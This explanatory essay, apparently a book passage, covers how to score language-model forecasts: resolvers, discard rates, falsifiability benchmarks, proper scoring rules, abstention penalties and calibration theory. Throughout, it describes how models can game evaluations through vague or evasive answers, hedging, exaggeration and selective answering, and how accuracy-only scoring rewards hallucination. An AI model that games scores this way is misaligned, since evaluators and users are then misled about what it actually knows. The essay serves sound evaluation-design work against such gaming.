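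Against human annotators, the resolver got the right yes-or-no answer 96.9 percent of the time. It left between 5 and 14 percent of each model's cruxes unresolved. The researchers examined 50 of these and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data unavailable | 50% | A company's revenue on a given day, shown on a live dashboard that nobody archives |
| Wrong timing | 18% | An official figure that comes out after the deadline |
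| Hard to observe | 32% | Whether at least two women will appear on the cover of *Time* in a given period |

Finding two covers would resolve the last example to "Yes", but resolving it to "No" requires checking every cover in the period. A strict resolver will therefore discard more true "No" answers than true "Yes" answers. Suppose that 30 of 100 questions should resolve to "Yes" and 70 to "No", and that the resolver confirms all 30 but only 50 of the 70. The share of "Yes" rises from 30 to 37.5 percent, and so does the accuracy of a model that always predicts "Yes". A lenient resolver has the reverse bias if it treats missing evidence as a "No", as Gemini did with the sanctions list.

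Many of these failures are not really the model's fault, and half of them are partly due to a resolver that could search only the news. Even so, Dai and colleagues gave every unresolvable crux a score of zero instead of dropping it, because models "could otherwise benefit from generating vague or non-resolvable questions". Zero is the lowest possible score, so a vague crux can never outscore a clear one.

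Averaging over resolved cruxes alone would have given a larger boost to the model that wrote more unusable questions. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest resolution rate, at 86.0 percent, and its score would have risen by 16 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 95.2 percent, and its score would have risen by 5 percent.

### Reporting what the evaluator discards

The same problem arises when models answer questions instead of writing them, and there it can be much larger. A resolver that discards every doubtful case will discard evasive answers, so they won't affect the score. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. The first gives a definite answer every time and is right on 70. The second gives a definite answer only on the 40 easiest questions, is right on 34 of them, and answers the other 60 with something like "it will depend on the data".

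| | Right | Wrong | Discarded | Accuracy without discards | Share right of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Second model | 34 | 6 | 60 | 85% | 34% |

An evaluator who publishes only the fourth column of figures will rank the evasive model first. The discard rate, 60 percent here, exposes vague forecasts, just as the non-empty rate exposes filters that delete every claim. A report should therefore always give each model's discard rate.

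The last column also has a weakness, because it counts both evasions and honest abstentions as errors. The safest approach is to publish the counts of right, wrong and discarded answers, and to list open abstentions separately from replies too vague to judge.

How the evaluator should treat a discard also depends on whether the question or the answer caused it. If the bank postpones its meeting, the evaluator should void the question for every model, including those whose answers looked good. If the question was sound but one model's answer was vague, the evaluator should count the discard in that model's record. An evaluator who voids questions one model at a time, after seeing the outcome, could remove a favored model's mistakes by calling them all ambiguous.

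Rejecting questions in advance can't hide evasive answers in this way, since no model has answered them yet, but it does affect what the test covers. Bosse and colleagues kept the questions that agents were sure they could resolve, which favors subjects with official announcements and published figures. A model might give definite answers on those subjects and still be evasive about whether a friend's business will do well.

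### Asking for the result that would prove a proposal wrong

Evaluators can also make the model write the criterion. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, did this for research proposals with the Lit2Test benchmark. This approach resembles the Registered Report, a format in which scientists commit to what would confirm or contradict their hypothesis before they collect data.

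Each model reads four machine-learning papers that leave some disagreement open, and then fills in six fields:

- the gap in the literature
- a hypothesis
- the smallest experiment that could test it
- the measurement that decides the matter
- the result that would support the hypothesis
- the result that would refute it

Two papers in one group disagreed about how models should answer questions about long documents. One credited a method that retrieves relevant passages and then reasons about them, and the other found that retrieving more text was enough. Of the two proposed experiments, the better one gave both methods the same amount of retrieved text, measured how often their answers made unsupported claims as that amount grew, and specified the result that would refute its hypothesis. The weaker one mentioned no such result and exceeded the stated budget.

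Wang and colleagues also judged ideas on this subject using two methods that are more common. In the first, a language model chose the better of two free-form ideas, and it picked the one from GPT-5.2. The second scored the ideas by how well they matched a later published paper. GLM-5's idea scored higher, but the result reversed when the researchers used a different later paper. Neither method had a shared rule for what makes a proposal good.

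The full benchmark has 200 groups of papers, with no paper in more than one group. Four models each wrote one proposal per group, 800 in total, which makes six pairs to compare within each group and 1,200 overall. A fifth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each pair twice without being told which model wrote which proposal. The order was reversed the second time because judges often favor a proposal for its position. Gemini chose the same winner both times in 950 pairs. In the other 250, the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie, and Wang and colleagues reported these pairs separately instead of averaging them.

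| Model | Stable wins | Stable losses | Order-sensitive pairs | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 424 | 49 | 127 | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 347 | 119 | 134 | 77.5% |
| GLM-5 | 118 | 343 | 139 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 439 | 100 | 21.4% |

Each pair is counted in the rows of two models, so the order-sensitive column adds up to 500. The ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the pairs, and a second judge model produced the same ranking. Even if every unstable pair had gone the way that changed the ranking most, the top two models would still have beaten the bottom two, but the order within each half could have changed.

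The human column comes from three computer-science students who judged 90 of the pairs. The students and Gemini agreed on 34 of the 39 pairs where both had a clear preference. But the students often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so their judgments are only rough support for the ranking.

To find out what separated the models, the researchers had the judge score 90 pairs on five qualities, again in both orders. The judge scored the two proposals differently on falsifiability in only 33 of 180 judgments, and falsifiability alone decided only 1. Whether the experiment was small and feasible mattered most. The students' falsifiability scores were also no higher for winning proposals than for losing ones.

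One explanation would be that the judge can't recognize an unfalsifiable proposal. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding an obvious defect to one field in each of 20 cases. The judge preferred the clean version in all 40 comparisons when the defect was in falsifiability, and did equally well when it was in the deciding measurement or the link with the literature. It detected subtler defects less reliably. For those in falsifiability, its net preference for the clean version was 0.54, where 0 would mean no preference. Harmless rewriting of the same text produced only ties, so the judge wasn't just reacting to style. The most likely explanation is therefore the one Wang and colleagues give, that nearly all current models meet a minimum standard of falsifiability when the form requires it, but differ in how good their experiments are.

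The researchers compared versions with and without a required field for a result that would refute the proposal. They found that the field made proposals easier to audit but no better as research. This is still useful to an evaluator, who can check a refuting result only if the model states it.

Nobody ran any of the 800 experiments, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would accept its own refuting result. The refuting result a model names may also rule out very little. Suppose a model hypothesizes that a new training method improves accuracy, and names a gain of 5 points as the supporting result and a loss of 20 points as the refuting one. Most of the plausible results lie between the two and count neither for nor against the hypothesis. If a loss of 20 points has a baseline probability of 0.01, the hypothesis has a content of 0.01, however precisely the model worded it. The evaluator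 should require a single threshold between supporting and refuting results, and should ask for the baseline probability of a result on the refuting side.

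## Scoring probabilities so that evasion does not pay

Once evaluators have used the resolution criteria to determine which outcome occurred, they can grade a forecast such as "70 percent for a cut" with a scoring rule. They mostly use the Brier score and the log score.

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

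Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the bank cuts and 0.49 if it doesn't. When a question has more than two outcomes, the evaluator adds up the squared gaps for all of them. The forecast "60 percent cut, 35 percent hold, 5 percent raise" scores 0.285 after a cut, 0.785 after a hold and 1.385 after a raise. Scores in this version range from 0 to 2, so they aren't comparable with scores for yes-or-no questions.

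The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln *p* if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

Higher log scores are better, and 0 is the best possible. The 70 percent forecast scores −0.36 if there is a cut and −1.20 if there isn't. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. A forecast of 1 percent for something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, and a log score of −4.6. A forecast of zero gets a log score of minus infinity, so evaluators usually set a floor.

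### Why the honest number scores best

Suppose the true probability of a cut is *q* and the model reports *p*. With probability *q* the bank cuts and the model loses (1 − *p*)². Otherwise it loses *p*². Its expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term *q*(1 − *q*) reflects how unpredictable the event is, so the model can lower its expected loss only by reducing (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. If a cut is 90 percent likely, reporting 90 percent gives an expected loss of 0.09, while an evasive answer of 50 percent gives 0.25. Exaggeration also raises the expected loss. If the true probability is 60 percent, reporting 100 percent raises it from 0.24 to 0.40.

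Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

Some more obvious ways of scoring forecasts are not strictly proper. A judge might count a hit whenever the event happens after a forecast above 50 percent, or fails to happen after one below. Forecasts of 51 and 99 percent then get the same score. A model whose actual estimate is 95 percent can report 51 without lowering its expected score, and if the event doesn't happen, the forecast can be excused as almost a coin toss. No other report has a higher expected score than the honest one, so the rule is proper, but it isn't strictly proper and does nothing to discourage evasion.

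Other rules are improper. If the loss is the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, a model whose estimate is 70 percent has an expected loss of 0.42 if it reports 70 percent but only 0.30 if it reports 100 percent, so it scores better by exaggerating. A lenient judge rewards hedging instead. If the judge accepts any forecast that gave the actual outcome at least 30 percent, a model that always answers "50 percent" passes every time, while an honest forecast of 90 percent fails one time in ten.

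### Calibration without commitment

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. It is reasonable to expect calibration, but a calibrated forecaster can still give no information.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested models on 965 yes-or-no questions about the news, and 28.5 percent of the events happened. Imagine a forecaster that answers "28.5 percent" to every question, whether it concerns a ceasefire, an election or an inflation figure. Of the events it gave 28.5 percent, exactly 28.5 percent happened, so its calibration is perfect. On the calibration measure in the study it would have beaten every model tested. (It would need to know the event rate, though even that turns out to be unnecessary for passing some calibration tests.)

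What this forecaster lacks is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two within the Brier score. The evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, all with probability *p*ₖ, and the event happened in a share *o*ₖ of them, and if *ō* is the share over all the questions, then

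average Brier score = Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

or in words, calibration error minus discrimination plus base uncertainty. The base uncertainty is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. With an event rate of 28.5 percent it is 0.285 × 0.715 ≈ 0.204, and this is also the constant forecaster's score, since its other two terms are zero.

We can compare it with two invented forecasters on 1,000 questions with the same event rate. Both forecasters rate the same 300 events as likely. Of those, 180 happen, as do 105 of the other 700. The first forecaster gives each event in the likely group a 60 percent chance and each of the rest 15 percent, while the second gives them 90 percent and 5 percent respectively.

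| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 28.5 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.204 | 0 |
| 60 or 15 percent | 0 | 0.043 | 0.161 | 21% |
| 90 or 5 percent | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.195 | 4% |

A calibration check alone can't distinguish the first two rows. It would also rank the constant forecaster above the overconfident one, even though only the overconfident one separates likely events from unlikely ones.

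The last column gives skill, the share of the baseline's loss that a forecaster removes:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one that matches the baseline (here, the constant forecaster) and negative for one that does worse. The baseline's score hardly depends on knowing the 28.5 percent in advance. In the questions that Turtel and colleagues used for training, the event rate was 27.0 percent, and a forecaster that repeated that figure throughout the test would also have scored 0.204.

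However, the choice of baseline can make a model look better than it is. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) describes a score above 0.25 as worse than random, because always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. By that standard, the constant forecaster's 0.204 would seem to show knowledge. A market price is a much harder baseline to beat. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a set made up mostly of questions with several outcomes. The best model scored 0.546, while Polymarket prices scored a better 0.498, so the model's skill relative to the market was about −10 percent.

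Skill scores are better for reporting a model's performance than for rewarding it. Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the baseline's loss also depends on the outcomes. The benefit of misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, but it is simpler to reward a model by its plain Brier or log score and report its skill score alongside.

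### Training one model with five proper rules

Proper rules all have the same ideal answer. Turtel and colleagues tested whether it still matters which one a developer trains with, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They had 7,076 training questions and the 965 test questions, all built from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The model made forecasts 7 to 90 days ahead and saw only news from before the forecast date.

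In training, the model wrote eight forecasts for a question, each with its own reasoning. A program scored each forecast against the outcome, and the training made forecasts that scored above the group's average more likely. Turtel and colleagues did this five times from the same starting point, changing only the scoring rule. They used the Brier, log and spherical scores and two "beta" scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

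People act on forecasts at different probability thresholds. Someone might cancel a picnic if rain is more than 40 percent likely, and someone else might evacuate a town if a flood is more than 5 percent likely. The beta scores differ in how much weight they give these thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 100 percent equally. Beta(2,8) gives most of its weight to low thresholds, such as the one for evacuation, and Beta(8,8) to thresholds near 50 percent.

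Each trained model then made five forecasts per test question, and the table gives the average results. The skill column is calculated from the 0.204 baseline. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that an event that happened got a higher probability than one that didn't. It measures discrimination, and a value of 0.5 means there is none.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Skill | Calibration error | AUC |
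|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 8.7% | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 18.9% | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 19.1% | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 17.6% | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 17.7% | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 15.1% | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rules helped. Brier training lowered the loss by 0.0213 (95 percent interval 0.0118 to 0.0314), which more than doubled the model's skill. Some of that improvement was possible without training, since taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model lowered its score to 0.1788.

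Training on a proper score improved the models' calibration much more than their discrimination, which is their ability to tell which events would happen. Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each gain came from correcting a systematic tilt in the probabilities, using more relevant information and cutting random variation. These reduced the untrained model's estimated loss by 5.8, 3.7 and 0.4 percent respectively for the Brier-trained model, and by 6.1, 1.3 and 2.6 percent for the log-trained model.

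The ranking at the top of the table is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the Brier and log training with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the average AUC was identical. But the Brier-trained models again used more information, and the log-trained models again had less bias and noise.

The rules could have these different effects because a finite amount of training never reaches the shared ideal. At each step the model learns from the differences in score between eight imperfect forecasts, and the rules size those differences very differently. Suppose an event happened, and compare a forecast of 2 percent with one of 10 percent, then a forecast of 50 percent with one of 58. In both pairs the second forecast is 8 points closer to the truth. Working out the gaps from the formulas gives:

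| Rule | Gain from 2% to 10% | Gain from 50% to 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.61 | 0.15 |
| Brier | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Spherical | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00003 | 0.11 |

The units differ from rule to rule, so the numbers are mainly useful for comparisons within a row. Correcting the low-end forecast improves the log score about eleven times as much as correcting the middle one, and the Brier score twice as much. It barely changes the Beta(8,8) score. Most of the events in this data didn't happen, so good forecasts often belong at the low end, which may be why the model trained with Beta(8,8) had the worst calibration of the five. That explanation is plausible but untested. Each beta rule had only one training run, and the Beta(8,8) model also wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the spherical one.

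The choice between the Brier and log scores matters little for deterring evasion, because both penalize a model for answering "50 percent" when it could give a better estimate.

### Charging for wide ranges

When a question asks for a quantity, the usual evasion is a range wide enough to contain the true value whatever happens, such as "between 2 and 6 percent" for interest rates. Checking how often the truth falls inside a model's ranges won't expose this, because the widest ranges contain it most often.

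Gneiting and Raftery propose the interval score, which charges for width as well as for missing. The forecaster gives a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α. The loss is

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the range)

For a 90 percent range, α is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range. Suppose the question is what the policy rate, now 4.00 percent, will be at the end of 2027. One model answers "3.25 to 4.00" and another answers "2 to 6".

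| Rate at the end of 2027 | "3.25 to 4.00" | "2 to 6" |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| 3.00 | 0.75 + 20 × 0.25 = 5.75 | 4.00 |
| 2.50 | 0.75 + 20 × 0.75 = 15.75 | 4.00 |

The wide range always receives a penalty of 4.00. The narrow range has a higher average penalty only if it misses by more than 0.16 points on average, counting each hit as a miss of zero.

The score is proper because its two penalties balance at an honest 90 percent range. Raising the upper end slightly always adds the extra width to the penalty, but reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount if the rate ends up above the range. Raising it therefore improves the expected score only while the chance of the rate ending up above it is more than 1 in 20. The lower end works the same way, so the best range leaves a 5 percent chance on each side.

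An answer that a cricketer had played "from 0 to 143" matches would have a loss of 143 from its width alone. "A positive integer" has no upper limit, so its loss would be infinite, even though it is true. Each loss is in the units of its question, so an evaluator can't average a loss in percentage points with one in cricket matches. Dividing each loss by that of a baseline range for the same question makes it possible to average them.

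### Penalties that make "I don't know" worthwhile

Many tests ask for a single answer, not a probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to account for the model's confidence in these tests too. The instructions state a threshold *t* and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 at 75 percent and 9 at 90 percent.

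If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its average score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. Penalties for wrong answers are not new, but earlier tests of language models seldom mentioned them in the instructions. A model that knows the penalty can adjust to it, as students do in exams.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, both to test models and to train them. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and an abstention earns 0. If an evaluator averaged the scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a model that answered only when its confidence exceeded *t* would lose half its Brier score, apart from a term that depends only on whether its answer was right. The Brier score therefore checks a model's confidence across the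 whole range rather than at a single threshold.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could rank that response below an answer with factual errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026, describes the rule as 1 for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This gives the same incentives and is easier to explain to a model.

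The *Nature* version also tests what the scoring does to a developer's choices. The researchers gave four models a simple safeguard. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. They then compared scores with and without the safeguard:

| Model | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, no safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, safeguard |
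|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for every one. When the score includes the penalty, the safeguard helps all four. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by always abstaining.

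### Who uses the penalty, and whether models respond

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a simplified form of this idea in AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics built for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its index runs from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that is wrong as often as it is right and no penalty for declining to answer. A wrong answer loses one point, as much as a right answer gains, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent confident. That threshold is too low for medical advice and perhaps too high for brainstorming. The firm's overall ranking of models still gives more weight to accuracy on these questions (10 percent in version 5.0) than to avoiding false answers (5 percent), according to Raschka in *AA Intelligence Index*.

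Laboratories also report net scores. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, which leaves it with a slightly lower net score. It would have looked better than Mythos 5 if only accuracy had been reported.

Stating a threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found no such pattern in smaller open models. Its main experiment tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 versions in total from different stages of training. At a threshold of 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. This rose to 91 percent when Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". But raising the threshold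 from 50 to 90 percent slightly lowered the abstention rate both with that line (by 0.8 percentage points) and without it.

Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it or abstain, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means perfect use of the threshold and 0 means ignoring it. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing its confidence against the stakes, because the model may only be responding to the phrase "I abstain".

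An evaluator can ask the model for its confidence separately and apply the threshold itself, so that the model no longer decides whether to answer. Moon tested this with confidence figures corrected on questions with known answers. The method clearly beat the models' own decisions at a 50 percent threshold when the corrections came from the same kind of question. When they came from a different question set, it did worse than the "I abstain" line at a 75 percent threshold.

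Stating the penalty doesn't help when a lenient judge accepts an evasive reply as correct. If the judge instead classes the reply as an abstention, it gets only the same score as "I don't know". Moon's main judge, a language model, classified each reply by its content and agreed with checked human and AI labels on 97.1 percent of a random sample. A simpler program that matched answers to a list and looked for a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence agreed on 83.8 percent.

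### Turning free text into a probability

All these rules need a number or a clear decision, and most answers contain neither. A person or program has to supply one by interpreting the answer, so the score partly reflects that interpretation.

Asking the model for a probability is the most direct solution, but it changes what the evaluator is testing. A model may produce a sensible 65 percent when asked for a number and still give ordinary users the answer "the bank will respond to the data". Kalai and colleagues also note that numerical probabilities can sound absurd in conversation, such as claiming to be 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

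*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses a dictionary of hedging phrases that assigns a range of values to "probably" and similar words in the text as written. An evaluator can score the middle of the range and both ends. If "probably a cut" could mean 55 to 85 percent, its Brier score after a cut is between 0.02 and 0.20. Reporting both figures shows how imprecise the wording was.

Kalai and colleagues suggest another method, which they call behavioral calibration. The evaluator asks the same question at several confidence thresholds and notes where the model stops answering. If a model answers at 50 and 75 percent but declines at 90, the evaluator can infer that its confidence is between 75 and 90 percent. This only works if the model's decisions are consistent, and Moon found that models were inconsistent on up to 40 percent of questions, for example declining at a low threshold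 but answering at a higher one.

An evaluator could also score the reader instead of the text. This is an illustration, not a published test. A reader, who may be a person or a language model, forecasts the bank's decision, reads the answer and forecasts again. The answer's score is the improvement in the reader's Brier score. Suppose the reader starts at 60, 35 and 5 percent for a cut, a hold and a raise:

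| Answer | Reader's new forecast | Improvement if the bank cuts | Improvement if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably a cut" | 75, 22 and 3 percent | +0.17 | −0.39 |
| "The bank will respond to the data" | 60, 35 and 5 percent | 0 | 0 |

The evasive answer gets no credit because it gives the reader no reason to change the forecast. Confident prose with no content might still sway a gullible reader's forecast and spoil the test, so the evaluator should use several readers and instruct them to rely only on the specific claims in the answer.

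None of these methods is standard yet. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* sorts replies only into correct, incorrect or abstaining, and leaves phrases such as "I would guess" to future work.

### Skipped questions and rare events

A forecaster can still look good under a proper score by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose two forecasters know that half of 100 events have a 5 percent chance of happening and the other half have a 50 percent chance. One forecasts all 100 and expects an average Brier score of 0.149. The other forecasts only the unlikely events and expects 0.048, so it appears three times as good even though both have the same knowledge.

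Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover the same set of cases. In Lu's test, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not answer 9 questions about relations between China and Taiwan, which Lu attributes to censorship. The expert forecasters in the same study answered only 47 percent of the questions, so a fair comparison with them has to use only the questions they answered.

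Giving every missing forecast a score is safer. Ye and colleagues replace each unusable forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes. In the example above, this would give the forecaster that skipped the even-odds events a score of 0.149 as well. Turtel and colleagues were harsher in training. They gave an answer without a readable probability no more reward than the worst possible forecast, so their model could never gain by leaving the number out.

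Even with full coverage, luck can decide a short contest. Lu cites an estimate that in a contest of 50 questions, a forecaster with substantial random error would beat a perfect one 24 percent of the time.

Rare events need far more questions. Suppose a disaster happens in 1 percent of cases, and one model says 1 percent each time while another says 2. The second model's estimate is twice the true rate, yet its expected Brier loss is only 0.0001 higher per question. It would take about 1,600 questions, with about 16 disasters among them, for that difference to reach twice its standard error. A model that always said "0 percent" would be just as hard to detect with the Brier score. With the log score, it would receive an infinite penalty at the first disaster, unless the evaluator had set a floor to limit the penalty.

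## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test

A forecaster that always gives the base rate is calibrated, but it has to know the base rate. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster doesn't need to know even that. By choosing its forecasts partly at random, it can be calibrated in the long run whatever the outcomes are. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that journals kept rejecting the paper on the ground that the result "cannot be true", so it took seven years to publish.

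The usual example in this literature is a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day and then sees whether it rained. The error of a forecast value, such as 70 percent, is the share of rainy days among the days with that forecast, minus the forecast. The calibration error is the weighted average of the absolute values of these errors, whereas Murphy's formula averages their squares.

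### Why a fixed rule fails

Suppose the forecaster follows a rule with no randomness, such as "announce the share of rainy days so far". Anyone who knows the rule can work out each forecast in advance. An opponent who controls the weather, whom Hart calls the rainmaker, can then make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. It rains on every day with a forecast of 30 percent, for example, and on no day with a forecast of 60 percent. Whatever the rule, every forecast value is off by at least 50 percentage points, so the calibration error never falls below 0.5.

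Real weather doesn't behave like this. The rainmaker is the worst case, so a guarantee that holds against the rainmaker holds for every sequence of outcomes.

The failure also depends on treating 49.9 and 50 percent as different forecasts. If a forecaster alternates between them, an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the weather can make it rain after every 49.9 and never after a 50. Each forecast is then badly wrong when scored separately, but the two are nearly right when scored together, because it rains half the time. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) shows that a fixed rule can pass even against such an opponent if the test smoothly groups nearby forecasts together.

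### How randomizing helps

*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual assumption that the opponent, here the rainmaker, sees everything the forecaster does except its random draws. The rainmaker may therefore know that the forecaster will say 25 percent with probability 0.4 and 50 percent with probability 0.6, but has to choose the weather without knowing which forecast it drew.

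Foster and Hart give a simple method for exploiting this. The forecaster uses a few evenly spaced values, here 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, and keeps track of the error of each. A value it has never used has an error of zero. Each day it applies two rules:

- If some value has an error of zero, forecast that value.
- Otherwise, find two neighboring values where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected error zero.

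Such a pair always exists. If no error is zero, the error at 0 percent must be positive and the error at 100 percent negative, so the sign changes somewhere in between.

Suppose the forecaster tries each value once in the first five days, and that it rains after the forecasts of 0 and 25 percent but not after the other three. The errors are then +1.00, +0.75, −0.50, −0.75 and −1.00. The next five days might go like this:

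| Day | Choice of forecast | Forecast | Weather | New error of that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% with probability 0.40, 50% with 0.60 | 50% | rain | 0 |
| 7 | 50%, because its error is zero | 50% | dry | −0.17 |
| 8 | 25% with probability 0.18, 50% with 0.82 | 50% | rain | 0 |
| 9 | 50%, because its error is zero | 50% | rain | +0.10 |
| 10 | 50% with probability 0.88, 75% with 0.12 | 75% | rain | −0.25 |

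On day 6 the expected error is 0.40 × 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0. Rain would worsen the record of the 25 percent forecast and improve that of the 50 percent forecast, and a dry day would do the reverse. Since the rainmaker doesn't know which value the forecaster drew, neither rain nor dry weather reliably worsens the forecaster's record.

Over these five days the calibration error falls from 0.80 to 0.375. In the long run, the method guarantees an expected error of at most half the spacing between the values. That limit is 0.125 here and would be 0.05 if the values were ten percentage points apart.

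The method requires no knowledge of how weather works. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it only repairs the past record. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys a wider family of methods that also make predictions by correcting past mistakes. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer first proposed this approach, which treats prediction as a game and keeps a chosen measure of error low whatever happens. The approach can achieve many kinds of calibration, and the survey also applies it to making decisions.

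### The minimax argument

Hart's proof shows that a strategy of this kind must exist, without constructing one:

1. Treat forecasting as a game with a fixed number of days. The rainmaker chooses the weather and the forecaster chooses forecasts in multiples of 10 percent. Either may randomize, and the forecaster wants a low calibration error.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. It could then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10 percent. Rounding would add at most 5 points of error, and over enough days luck would add at most another 5.
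3. The forecaster therefore has a reply to every possible strategy of the rainmaker that keeps the expected error to 10 points.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to two-player games with finitely many strategies in which the players may randomize. It implies that if a player has a good enough reply to each strategy of the opponent, that player also has a single randomized strategy that is good enough against all of them.

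The strategy in step 4 doesn't depend on what the rainmaker does, so the forecaster can use it without knowing anything. In general, we can't infer that one reply succeeds against every rainmaker strategy just because each strategy has a successful reply, just as we can't infer that all children have the same mother because each child has one. The inference is valid here only because the game is finite and the players can randomize.

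Hart also calculates how long the forecaster needs. With *N* values spaced 1/*N* apart and *T* days, the expected error is at most

1/(2*N*) + ½√(*N*/*T*)

where the first term comes from rounding and the second from luck. When *T* is *N*³, both terms equal 1/(2*N*) and the total is 1/*N*. An error of 10 points therefore takes at most 1,000 days, and an error of 1 point at most a million.

### Other tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

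Stricter calibration tests can catch some forecasters who know nothing, but not all of them. Suppose two dry days and two rainy days alternate forever. A constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated over all days, over the even days and over the odd days. But it always rains after two dry days, so a test that checked the days following them separately would catch this forecaster. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), describes a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any countable list of such checks, including every check that a computer program could carry out.

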